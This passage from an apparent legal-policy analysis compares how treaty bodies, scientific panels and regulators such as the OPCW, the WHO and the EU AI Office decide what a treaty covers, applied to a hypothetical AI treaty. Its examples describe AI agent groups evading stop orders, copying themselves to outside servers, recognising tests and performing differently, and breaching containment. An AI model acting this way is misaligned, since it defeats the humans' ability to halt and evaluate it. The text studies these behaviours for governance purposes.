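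In 2013, the parties adopted an amendment to the Protocol (described in IEAGHG 2013). Under its new Article 6bis, parties "shall not allow" listed kinds of marine geoengineering (deliberate large-scale interventions in the sea) unless the list permits them under a licence. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity on the list. The amendment needs acceptance from two-thirds of the parties to enter into force, and would then bind only those that had accepted it. By 2024, only a handful of the roughly fifty parties had accepted it, so it was not in force.

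A company could argue that the parties would not have amended the Protocol if it had already covered fertilisation. The parties seem to have anticipated this argument, because the amending resolution, which the IMO has published, recalls their 2008 agreement that fertilisation was within scope. The London Convention's parties had combined interpretation and amendment before. In 1990, they resolved that the Convention was the right forum for dealing with radioactive waste placed under the seabed from ships, and in 1993 they amended an annex to ban the dumping of radioactive waste. The International Law Commission treats that amendment as confirming the earlier interpretation.

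The parties have returned to resolutions while they wait for enough acceptances of the 2013 amendment. The London Convention and London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2024) contains a new draft resolution that a legal working group prepared for the parties' 2024 meeting. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise agree within a year that it covers agent groups, and then wait more than a decade for the amendment that would settle the matter.

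### The vote on aerosolised drugs

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose, such as law enforcement, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Its parties disagreed about whether the law-enforcement exemption lets police use aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* quotes the US State Department as saying that Russia used such chemicals to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002 and that 129 hostages died. The department also suspected some countries of using the exemption to hide weapons work.

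In March 2021, the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) recommended that the full conference adopt a text on the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Each of the conference's 193 members has one vote. The text eventually had 52 sponsors (OPCW, 2021), and the conference adopted it on 1 December by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that this use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

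The conference had no express power to interpret the Convention. It cited its general powers to review scientific developments and to decide any question the council brings to it. It also relied on the organisation's scientific advisers, who had found that these drugs do not meet the definition of a riot control agent and can have a very low safety margin when used as an aerosol. Because the understanding is based on current science, the conference asked the advisers to keep the subject under review.

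Russia's main objection was that the majority was in effect amending the Convention. Its ambassador, A.V. Shulgin, told the council that the understanding circumvented Article XV, under which a single negative vote can defeat an amendment (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, 2021). Oleg Ryazantsev, a deputy industry minister, repeated the charge at the conference (*Statement by Mr O. N. Ryazantsev*, 2021). The State of Palestine (2021) supported efforts to prohibit the practice but abstained for a related reason. It said the text did not reflect any common understanding and did not even define the chemicals.

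Palestine was right about the common understanding, because under the Whaling judgment a text that ten parties voted against can't be a subsequent agreement. The charge that the decision amended the Convention is weaker. The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon was never limited to a list of named chemicals, and it already required a chemical's type and quantity to fit its purpose. Deciding that an aerosol with a very low safety margin fails that requirement looks like applying the text. TASS reported that Shulgin later objected that about 10,000 such substances exist, with uses in agriculture and medicine, but the decision covers only their aerosolised use in law enforcement.

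The decision's legal effect is therefore uncertain. Strictly, Conclusion 11 does not apply, because the conference is an organ of an international organisation and so falls under Conclusion 12. Under that conclusion, an organisation's practice may contribute to interpreting its founding treaty, so the vote has some weight. But the Convention does not say that the conference's interpretation binds a party that voted against it, and Russia can continue to defend its own interpretation. The 85 states that voted in favour would find it much harder to claim later that their police could use these aerosols.

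Voting also has a drawback for the organisation. The session report from the OPCW (2021) shows that states could not agree even on the budget, which passed by 102 votes to 12. Russia and Palestine asked for a return to consensus. Russia had its own interest in this, because consensus would have let it veto the aerosol decision. Still, a party that expects to lose votes has less reason to cooperate with inspections, and an AI treaty might need that cooperation more than it needs a clear definition.

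### The World Trade Organization's express power

The treaty that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) avoids much of this uncertainty. Article IX:2 gives the Ministerial Conference and the General Council, in which every member sits, "the exclusive authority to adopt interpretations" of the organisation's main agreements. An interpretation needs the support of three-fourths of the members. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, described these interpretations as binding on all members, including those that voted against them.

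This majority is hard to reach because it is a share of all members, including those absent from the vote. With 166 members, the WTO needs 125 votes in favour, so 42 members can block an interpretation by staying away. Under the same rule, the OPCW would have needed 145 votes for its decision on aerosols. The decision received 85, which was 89% of the votes cast for or against but 44% of the membership.

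Article IX:2 of the WTO Agreement prohibits members from using their power to interpret the treaty in a way that would undermine its rules on amendment. Otherwise, a majority could impose a new duty by calling it an interpretation. The Appellate Body read this limit to mean that an interpretation may clarify an existing obligation but not change its content. The article doesn't specify who decides whether a majority has clarified an obligation or changed it.

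WTO members adopted no interpretations under this clause in the organisation's first 25 years. In 2001, ministers agreed by consensus that the "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it should normally be at least six months. Indonesia later relied on this when it challenged a US ban on clove cigarettes that took effect three months after publication. In 2012, the Appellate Body held that the ministers' decision was not an interpretation under Article IX:2, because the council responsible for trade in goods had not first recommended it. But the decision was still a subsequent agreement on the treaty's meaning, because all the members had agreed to it, and the Appellate Body ruled against the United States on this point. The parties can therefore interpret a treaty by ordinary agreement even when it gives them an express power of interpretation.

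### Three governments and their arbitrators

A small group of parties can agree on an interpretation much faster, and may have more opportunity to misuse that power. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) let foreign investors take a government to arbitration. It also created a commission of ministers from Canada, Mexico and the United States, which worked by consensus. Under Article 1131(2), the commission's interpretations bound the arbitrators.

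NAFTA promised foreign investors treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". Pope & Talbot, an American timber company, claimed that Canada had broken this promise. In April 2001, the arbitrators ruled in the company's favour and held that fair treatment was a separate duty that went beyond the minimum standard in customary international law. In July, before the arbitrators had decided how much Canada owed, the commission, made up of Canada and the other two treaty parties, declared in a note that the promise required nothing beyond that minimum.

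In their 2002 award, the arbitrators said that if they had to decide the question, they would find that the note was an amendment, which would have required approval through each country's domestic procedures. They avoided ruling on this by finding that Canada's conduct also fell below the customary minimum, so the company won on either reading.

Other NAFTA arbitrators disagreed. In a 2003 award, the tribunal hearing a claim by the Canadian steel company ADF against the United States said that no guide to the parties' intentions could be more authoritative than a statement from all of them. It also found nothing in NAFTA that let arbitrators treat an interpretation as an amendment and disregard it.

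The ADF tribunal probably had the better legal argument. All three parties had agreed, so no state was acquiring an obligation against its will, and NAFTA expressly made such notes binding. But the Pope & Talbot arbitrators were right that a government can use an interpretive power to improve its position in a case it is already losing. An AI treaty could deal with this by providing that new interpretations don't apply to disputes already under way. A dangerous system already in dispute might then escape the new interpretation, so the drafters would need a separate safeguard for urgent cases.

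### The agent group under different voting rules

Suppose that the invented AI treaty has 60 parties and the objecting state asks them to adopt its text on agent groups.

Under consensus, the home state or any of the other 59 parties can block the decision by objecting, so a friendly government could block it on the home state's behalf. If the home state lets the text through but records that it does not accept the substance, the meeting has adopted a decision, but the parties have not agreed on what the treaty means. If the home state does accept the substance, everyone who interprets the treaty has to take the decision into account, and the home state can't easily disown it when its developer builds a more profitable group of agents two years later. The International Law Commission considers that good faith normally prevents a party from simply abandoning a shared interpretation that others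 have come to rely on.

If the treaty allows votes but does not expressly let the meeting interpret it, the objecting state might win by 59 to 1 and still not have a subsequent agreement. The vote would be strong evidence of what most parties think, and the home state would probably have to explain itself, but there would be no ruling that the agents are covered.

This would change if the treaty expressly allowed the parties to interpret it by a three-fourths vote of all parties. An interpretation would then need 45 of the 60 votes, so the home state could block it only if at least 15 other parties also voted no, abstained or stayed away. If it passed, it would bind all 60 parties, including the home state. The home state could then argue only that the majority had undermined the amendment rules, and that argument would be hard to win when the treaty's wording is as general as "an AI system".

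Small differences in how the treaty counts votes could decide the result. Suppose that 24 parties vote in favour, 8 vote against and 28 abstain. The votes in favour are exactly three-fourths of the votes cast, but only 40% of all parties. The agents would be covered if the treaty counted votes cast, but not if it counted all parties. Many governments that depend on the home state for computing power or AI services would probably prefer to abstain.

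A council of two states, like the one MIRI's draft starts with, needs only two signatures to make a decision. As under that draft, the home state can block a decision if it sits on the council but otherwise has no say. The council's interpretation binds a home state outside it only if the treaty expressly says so. NAFTA's three ministers could claim to speak for all the parties because there were only three. Two states out of 60 can't, so without an express clause their agreement would show only how those two read the treaty. With such a clause, they could quickly bring the agents under the treaty.

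## Findings by scientific bodies

In a vote on the agent group, many governments would consider their relations with the home state before the test results. Drafters who want the evidence to count for more could give part of the decision to scientists. Several treaties already do this, but they differ widely in how much weight they give the scientists' findings.

The weakest form of finding is advice that governments may ignore. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Director-General appoints experts to a Scientific Advisory Board. They serve as individuals and advise the Director-General and, through the Director-General, the member states. The conference of member states cited the board's advice when it voted on aerosolised drugs in 2021. But the advice did not require anyone to hold a vote, and Russia could reject the outcome without answering the board's reasoning about safety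 margins.

A recommendation has more force if the political body can refuse it but can't act without it. Under the Rotterdam Convention, which regulates trade in hazardous chemicals, the parties decide whether to add a chemical to the treaty's list, but normally only after an expert committee has recommended it.

Scientists have the most authority when the political body must accept their findings on scientific matters. Under the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, the assessments of the World Health Organization (WHO) are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but governments still make the final decision by vote.

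### How the 1971 convention adds a drug

The 1971 convention covers a drug only if it is on one of four lists, called schedules, which carry different levels of control. The convention defines a "psychotropic substance" as any substance on these lists, so no one has to interpret a general definition. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 states, can change the lists without amending the treaty.

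A party or the WHO starts the procedure by notifying the UN Secretary-General, who passes the information to the parties and the Commission. (The parties may also have to consider temporary controls while the assessment is under way.) The WHO then applies a test with two parts:

- **Effects.** The drug must be able to produce dependence and also stimulate or depress the central nervous system, causing hallucinations or disturbing movement, thinking, behaviour, perception or mood. Alternatively, it must be able to produce abuse and ill effects similar to those of a drug already on a list.
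- **Abuse.** There must be enough evidence that people abuse the drug, or are likely to, to make it a public health and social problem "warranting" international control.

If the drug meets both parts, the WHO sends the Commission an assessment of how likely abuse is, how serious the problem is and how useful the drug is in medicine, and can also recommend particular controls. The Commission may then add the drug if two-thirds of its members (36 of 53) agree.

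The Commission must accept the WHO's medical and scientific assessment, but it may also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors. It could accept that a sedative causes dependence and still leave it off the lists because controls would make it too hard for hospitals in poor countries to obtain. It would struggle to justify listing a drug that the WHO had found harmless, because it must accept that finding.

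This division of work is not entirely clear, because the convention requires the WHO's finding to cover whether a problem warrants international control, which is partly a question of policy. A government that disagreed with the WHO on this point could argue that it is not a medical or scientific matter and so does not bind the Commission.

A state that opposes a new listing has two protections. The decision takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates it, and before then a party can give written notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls. It must give its reasons and still apply a minimum set of controls, including licences and trade restrictions. Any party can also ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, which remains in effect during the review. The Council can confirm, alter or reverse it. The convention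 doesn't expressly require the Council to accept the WHO's findings, so governments might use the review to overturn a decision whose scientific basis they couldn't challenge the first time.

This procedure can expand the treaty much more easily than an amendment can. A proposed amendment that the Council circulates to the parties takes effect automatically only if none of them rejects it within eighteen months. Adding a new drug takes 36 votes in the Commission, where most parties to the convention have no seat.

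### The 2020 vote on cannabis

In 2020, the Commission split almost evenly over expert advice on cannabis. It voted under a separate treaty, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which gives the WHO a different role. The Commission can change the 1961 schedules only as the WHO recommends, but it can reject a recommendation. It decides by a simple majority of those voting.

In January 2019, the WHO made eight recommendations on cannabis and related substances. One was to remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV, which is for drugs considered especially harmful and of little medical value, but keep them in Schedule I. The Commission postponed the vote twice. More than 600 experts from over 100 states attended meetings on the proposals, according to *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), a statement from the UN Office on Drugs and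 Crime. On 2 December 2020, the Commission accepted the change to Schedule IV by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. Under the 1971 convention, the same proposal would have been nine votes short of passing.

None of the other recommendations succeeded. The governments on the Commission voted 27 to 24 against removing cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I. Experts had also proposed a footnote exempting preparations that consist mainly of cannabidiol and contain no more than 0.2% THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. The governments rejected it 43 to 6. The footnote resembles a computation threshold in an AI treaty because it would have set a number below which the controls did not apply.

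The voting results alone don't show whether governments doubted the medical evidence. The roll call in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020) lists Canada, India, South Africa and the United States among the supporters. According to WOLA, an advocacy group critical of cannabis prohibition, Russia had organised a bloc, including 15 voting members, to jointly oppose any change to the schedules. Opposing every change suggests an objection to the policy more than to particular findings.

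The change had little practical effect because cannabis is still in Schedule I and therefore subject to all levels of control under the 1961 treaty. The Office of Drug Control, which cast Australia's vote, describes the change in *Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on recommendations for cannabis* as recognising that many countries use cannabis medically.

A delay like the 23 months of deliberation on cannabis would be a bigger problem for an AI treaty. Cannabis changed little in that time, but the developer of the agent group could have replaced its model several times.

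### Twenty years of objections over asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of the chemicals on its list to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept them. Governments report the chemicals they have banned or restricted, and the treaty's Chemical Review Committee, a group of 31 experts, checks whether those measures meet the treaty's criteria, including that they rest on an evaluation of the risks. If a chemical qualifies, the committee recommends it to the conference of the parties, which can list it only by consensus.

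Before the parties met in October 2006, the committee found that chrysotile, or white asbestos, met the criteria. Most participants supported the listing, but Canada, India, Russia and several others blocked it. Canada, Kyrgyzstan and Ukraine objected again in 2011, this time with Kazakhstan and Vietnam, according to a UN spokesman quoted by Insurance Journal (2011).

In 2017 the parties again failed to list chrysotile asbestos, despite the committee's recommendation, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. IndustriALL, a global union federation, named India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe among the objectors in *Rotterdam Convention discredited as chrysotile asbestos fails to be listed*. Hazards, a campaigning magazine on workplace safety, reported that unions supported a proposal at the same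 conference to allow listing by a 75% vote, but that governments opposed to listing asbestos blocked that too.

At the latest conference, in Geneva in April and May 2025, the parties listed the pesticide carbosulfan and some products containing another pesticide, fenthion. They again failed to agree on listing chrysotile. It had been on the agenda for 20 years, longer than any other chemical the committee had proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on environmental talks. The parties will consider it again at their next conference, tentatively planned for 19 to 30 April 2027 in Panama City.

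Under the consensus rule, a state that sells asbestos can block a listing even if it accepts everything in the committee's report. The dispute concerned a trade worth roughly $600 million a year in 2005, and listing would not have banned that trade. Under the same rule, the home state of a leading AI company would have much more reason to object to a finding that restricted the company's AI agents.

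### Two expert panels on AI

In August 2025, the UN created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) directs the panel to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military AI. The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

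The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American representative said that her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel. Its findings are not binding, and the United States would presumably object more strongly if they were.

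The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its environment and its users. It also finds that testing one agent alone can't detect the risks that emerge among several. Both findings bear on the agent group. The panel first met in March 2026 and published the report, which contains its first findings, in July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

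The objecting state could cite the first of these findings as evidence that "an AI system" means the whole group. But the panel was describing what evaluators should test, which doesn't establish what the parties agreed to in the treaty. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not affect any state's position on any multilateral agreement. Expert opinions can still come to influence how a treaty is interpreted, as those of the International Labour Organization's expert committee have.

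The panel has no power to rule on individual systems. It could discuss a named system in one of its briefs, using published research, but it has no right to test the system or demand the developer's records. The EU's scientific panel has slightly more power because it can alert regulators to a risk from a particular model.

The *International AI Safety Report* is also advisory. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel. The second edition, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI and leaves policy to governments. The report has no procedure for deciding whether a particular system falls under a treaty. The UN panel cites it for several findings, so agreement between the two is not always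 independent confirmation.

### What scientists could settle about the agents

Suppose the invented AI treaty copied the 1971 drug convention and made a scientific panel's findings binding on scientific matters. If the panel tested the agents and again found that a single agent evades a stop order in 1 trial out of 2,000 and the full group in 1 out of 20, the home state would have to accept both rates.

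One government can still deny that an evasion rate of 1 in 20 is a "serious risk", perhaps because each evasion lasted only a few seconds and an engineer could have cut the power. The objecting government can reply that even 1 in 2,000 is too high for agents that receive thousands of stop orders a day. Both governments have read the data correctly, but they disagree about how much risk to tolerate, and testing cannot resolve that disagreement.

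The parties could agree in advance on what counts as a serious risk. An annex could state that a system poses one if it evades a stop order in more than 1 trial in 1,000 under a specified test. Governments would then have chosen the tolerable level, and the scientists would only have to measure. Water regulators do much the same when they set a limit for lead and send samples to a laboratory. A result of 1 in 20 would be far over the limit, and the home state would have little left to dispute.

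The method is less decisive close to the limit. One evasion in 2,000 trials is half the permitted rate, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 420, which is over the limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the panel would need about 3,000 trials without an evasion. That may be practical for one agent, but it would be very expensive for several hundred agents working together for days. The annex would therefore also have to specify how certain the panel must be.

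A fixed limit also covers only the dangers the drafters thought of. A group that obeyed every stop order but had already copied itself to outside servers would pass the test. The 1971 convention partly avoids this problem because a new drug can qualify if its ill effects resemble those of a listed one. An AI treaty could likewise let the panel find that a new system has dangerous abilities similar to those of a system already covered. This would cover more unforeseen systems but give the panel more discretion, because similarity is harder to measure than a rate of evasion.

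### Access, industry ties and disagreement

A panel can't test an unreleased AI model unless the developer provides it, whereas a pharmacologist can often test a drug without the manufacturer's permission. According to the United Nations report, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The developer of the agent group could share accurate results for single agents and nothing else, and the panel would have to report a rate of 1 in 2,000. The UN panel also warns that models may recognise a test and perform differently. The treaty would therefore need to give its panel the right to run the full group and to examine records of what the agents did outside the tests.

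Many of the people best able to run those tests work for AI companies. The UN panel reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and some of the panel's members also come from the private sector, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The General Assembly's resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but it does not require them to step aside when a subject affects their employer. That may be acceptable for an annual survey of research, but a panel whose finding could stop one company's product would need a stricter rule.

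The industry would still have influence if company employees were kept off the panel. In the asbestos dispute, the committee recommended the listing, but producers could still rely on governments to object for them. Hazards reported a complaint from the trade union confederation ITUC that an industry association had got the recommendation blocked.

Experts will also disagree. The UN panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. This works for a survey, which can describe both sides of a dispute, but a decision on whether the agreement covers a system has to be yes or no. If 21 of 40 experts thought the agents exceeded the limit, a majority rule would produce an answer, but the home state would object that it was a vote rather than a scientific finding.

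The UN panel found that AI is making it progressively easier for non-experts to develop and use biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood. A treaty that covered a system only after scientists had found it dangerous would not cover systems whose risk was still this uncertain.

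## Decisions by a secretariat, director or executive agency

Someone may have to decide within a week whether the agent group falls under the treaty, without waiting for better evidence as scientists can. A conference of all the parties usually meets once a year or less often. Many treaties therefore let permanent officials apply the parties' definition to individual cases.

The staff work every day and can include engineers who see dozens of cases, while a diplomat might see one in a career. They can also read a developer's test logs under a duty of secrecy, but the developer would be unlikely to give those logs to 60 governments, some of which host its competitors.

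The drawback is that a series of decisions can turn into a rule. Suppose that in March the secretariat of the invented treaty finds that 400 agents running on one model are "an AI system" because they exchange messages. In June it reaches the same result for a group of 40. In September it considers two groups that belong to different companies and trade with each other, and it counts them as one system for the same reason. Each decision is a small step from the last, and the staff have good reason to treat similar cases alike. By December, lawyers are telling developers that exchanging messages is the test. No government voted for that test, and the parties might well have rejected it if someone had proposed it in March.

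### How the EU classifies a model

The best working example for AI is the EU's AI Act, which is supranational law rather than an ordinary treaty. It applies directly to companies, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them without going through their governments. A treaty secretariat normally deals only with states.

Most of the Act does not concern catastrophe, but it has a tier for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers have extra duties to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and chemical or biological incidents, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A model can enter this tier in two ways.

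Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model belongs in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft, and DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the Act's threshold. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power given by the EU's legislators. Either the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, can block such an act.

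The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, according to *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition. The second trigger matters because developers allocate computing power long before they use it, according to *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. If a company commits in January to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will end in June, its two weeks start in January. The Commission's guidelines confirm that notification may be due before training is complete, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

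**Rebuttal.** When it notifies the Commission, the developer may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company might argue that its model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, does little besides predict the weather. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them, and the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. The burden of proof is on the developer, who also has the best evidence. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

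The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, by decision, as belonging to the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria are in an annex, which the Commission can update by delegated act. For unforeseen systems, this is the most important part of the procedure. If a developer builds a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission can still designate the model.

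According to *Recital 113* in Mishcon de Reya's copy, the EU's scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, about a model that may belong in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission doesn't have to designate the model after an alert, and it can designate a model without one, so the panel has less control than the Rotterdam Convention's chemicals committee.

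**Reassessment.** Six months after the Commission designates a model, its developer can ask the Commission to reassess the designation. The request must contain new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. As worded, Article 52 gives this right only to developers whose models the Commission designated, so it gives no equivalent right to a developer that failed to rebut the 10^25 presumption.

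**Review in court.** A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a designation. The case would start in the General Court, with an appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Judges decide for themselves what the legal terms mean, but on complex technical assessments they usually intervene only if the Commission has made a manifest error. The closest precedent is under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that also uses numerical thresholds to create a presumption that companies can rebut. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation as a "gatekeeper" under that law, and the General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. A developer that disputes the Commission's view of its model's capabilities would probably find it similarly hard to win.

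No such court could review a treaty secretariat's decisions unless the parties created one or gave an existing court that power, and MIRI's draft does neither.

### How the Commission reads its own law

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by whether it "displays significant generality", but sets no numerical threshold for this. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

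The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page explains that the guidelines are not legally binding, but state the Commission's interpretation and will guide its enforcement. A company that trained a chatbot with 2 × 10^23 FLOP could argue in court that its model lacked significant generality. Most companies would presumably comply instead, since that costs less than a lawsuit, so a number that no legislator voted for can become the working definition. Companies also benefit, because they can check a number before training but would struggle to check "significant generality".

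The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission says in an answer on its help site that the Act's existing definitions cover them. It adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

This approach would avoid much of the argument about the several hundred agents. The EU designates models, so the Commission wouldn't need to decide whether the group is one system or several hundred. It could designate the model they all run on, citing its autonomy, and the developer's duties would then extend to the risks of running it in large groups.

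This approach works less well if a second company assembles the group of agents from someone else's model. The duties for systemic risk fall on the model's provider. Orrick notes that, under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model may become a provider itself, and that the amount of computation it uses for the change is one indication of whether it has. But connecting agents to each other changes no parameters, so the second company would probably not count as a provider, even if the danger came entirely from how it connected them.

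### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model, require developers to reduce risks, ask them to withdraw a model from the market, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But it says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so the AI Office must already have had a working list of those providers.

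The scientific panel, whose 60 members include specialists in loss of control, has helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. That account does not mention a qualified alert.

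The designation power is well specified but, as far as outsiders can tell, untested. Public accounts up to early December 2026 report no designation of a model below the threshold, no rebuttal and no court case over classification. Developers may still have objected, because they submit notifications through a confidential channel, and a successful rebuttal might be visible only as the model's absence from the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish.

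Critics doubt how independent the Commission's decisions can be when its information comes from the companies. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena argues that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on developers' own criteria, and that companies choose when to stop testing without having to disclose this as a decision. An open letter from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including how much computation they used. Such checks affect scope directly because a company that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25 would avoid the presumption, and an official who couldn't measure the run would need another reason to suspect it.

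### How common designation is

Few governments have given an authority the power to designate an AI model as covered by their rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the EU and nineteen countries and territories. Seventeen of the twenty have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a close equivalent. Fifteen of those cover a model only if it matches a written description, produces a named kind of content, or both. The other two, the EU and South Korea, also use a capability threshold and let an authority designate models.

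The sample includes France and Germany, which Schwab and colleagues scored on their domestic rules alone. EU law applies in both, so the Commission's designations also count there, and the power to designate exists in four of the twenty jurisdictions. The researchers chose jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, which excludes the United States and China, and they warn against generalising from the sample. They read legal texts but did not observe how officials apply them.

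Designation powers are rare, so by joining an AI treaty that included one, most of these governments would accept from an international body a power they have not given their own regulators. Officials in the other fifteen jurisdictions also have to interpret the description when they apply it. But a developer there can argue that its product doesn't match the description, whereas under a designation power it has to argue about what its model can do.

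### The World Health Organization's emergency power

The WHO gives a comparable power to its Director-General, who determines whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The regulations once covered only a short list of named diseases, but the current definition, from 2005, can cover a previously unknown disease. The Director-General must consult the affected state and consider the advice of an emergency committee of experts, but makes the final decision alone.

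In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the spread of mpox, a viral disease, an international emergency, although most of his committee had not favoured it. He had the legal authority to do so. His supporters could say that the regulations don't leave the decision to a committee vote because a divided committee would delay action while an outbreak grew. But the word "extraordinary" in the definition is no more precise than "serious risk", so critics might worry that if the Director-General can go against most of his own experts, the definition means whatever he thinks it means.

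Objections based on sovereignty became stronger after the covid-19 pandemic. In 2024 the member states amended the regulations and added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General also declares. The amendments would bind any state that did not reject them in time. The United States rejected them in July 2025, arguing that they would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions and would infringe American sovereignty.

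A declaration under the International Health Regulations carries only temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding advice. The 2024 amendments did not change this, and many governments closed their borders during the covid-19 pandemic against the WHO's advice. This is the usual reply to the objection, but it only partly answers it, because other agreements can attach consequences to the same declaration. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in 2025, would require participating manufacturers to supply the WHO with a share of their vaccines in a pandemic emergency. A state may therefore accept a power of declaration that is harmless at the time, and another treaty may later make that power more important.

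The AI secretariat could not give this reply if its decision that the treaty covers the agents obliged the home state to stop them. The Director-General in MIRI's draft could not give it either, because the Director-General's emergency changes to the limits would bind everyone for thirty days. Governments have fought even over a declaration that leads only to advice, so they will probably insist on tighter criteria, a right of appeal or a veto before they let an official make a binding one. As a compromise, the official's finding could create only a duty to share information and allow testing, and the parties or their council would decide whether to order the agents stopped.

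### How the nuclear agency separated old authority from new

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem with more restraint. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Until the early 1990s, they concentrated on the material and sites that each state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The agency needed better methods, but its powers came from agreements that states had signed years earlier.

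The secretariat developed a package of new measures and concluded that it already had authority for some of them, such as taking swabs to look for traces of enriched uranium at places inspectors already had the right to visit. The safeguards agreements cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and the agency's governing board had confirmed in 1992 that this includes material a state has failed to declare. Taking swabs was therefore a new way to carry out an existing task.

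Other measures went further. The agency wanted information about research that involved no nuclear material and about factories that made equipment such as centrifuges, as well as access to places outside the declared sites. The secretariat accepted that it needed fresh consent from states for these measures. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which set out the extra duties for each state to accept or decline.

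An AI secretariat could copy this. Before it used a new method or extended the treaty to a new kind of system, it would publish its legal reasoning and state whether it was relying on existing authority or asking for more. For the agent group, the result might look like this:

| Proposed step | Existing authority or fresh consent? |
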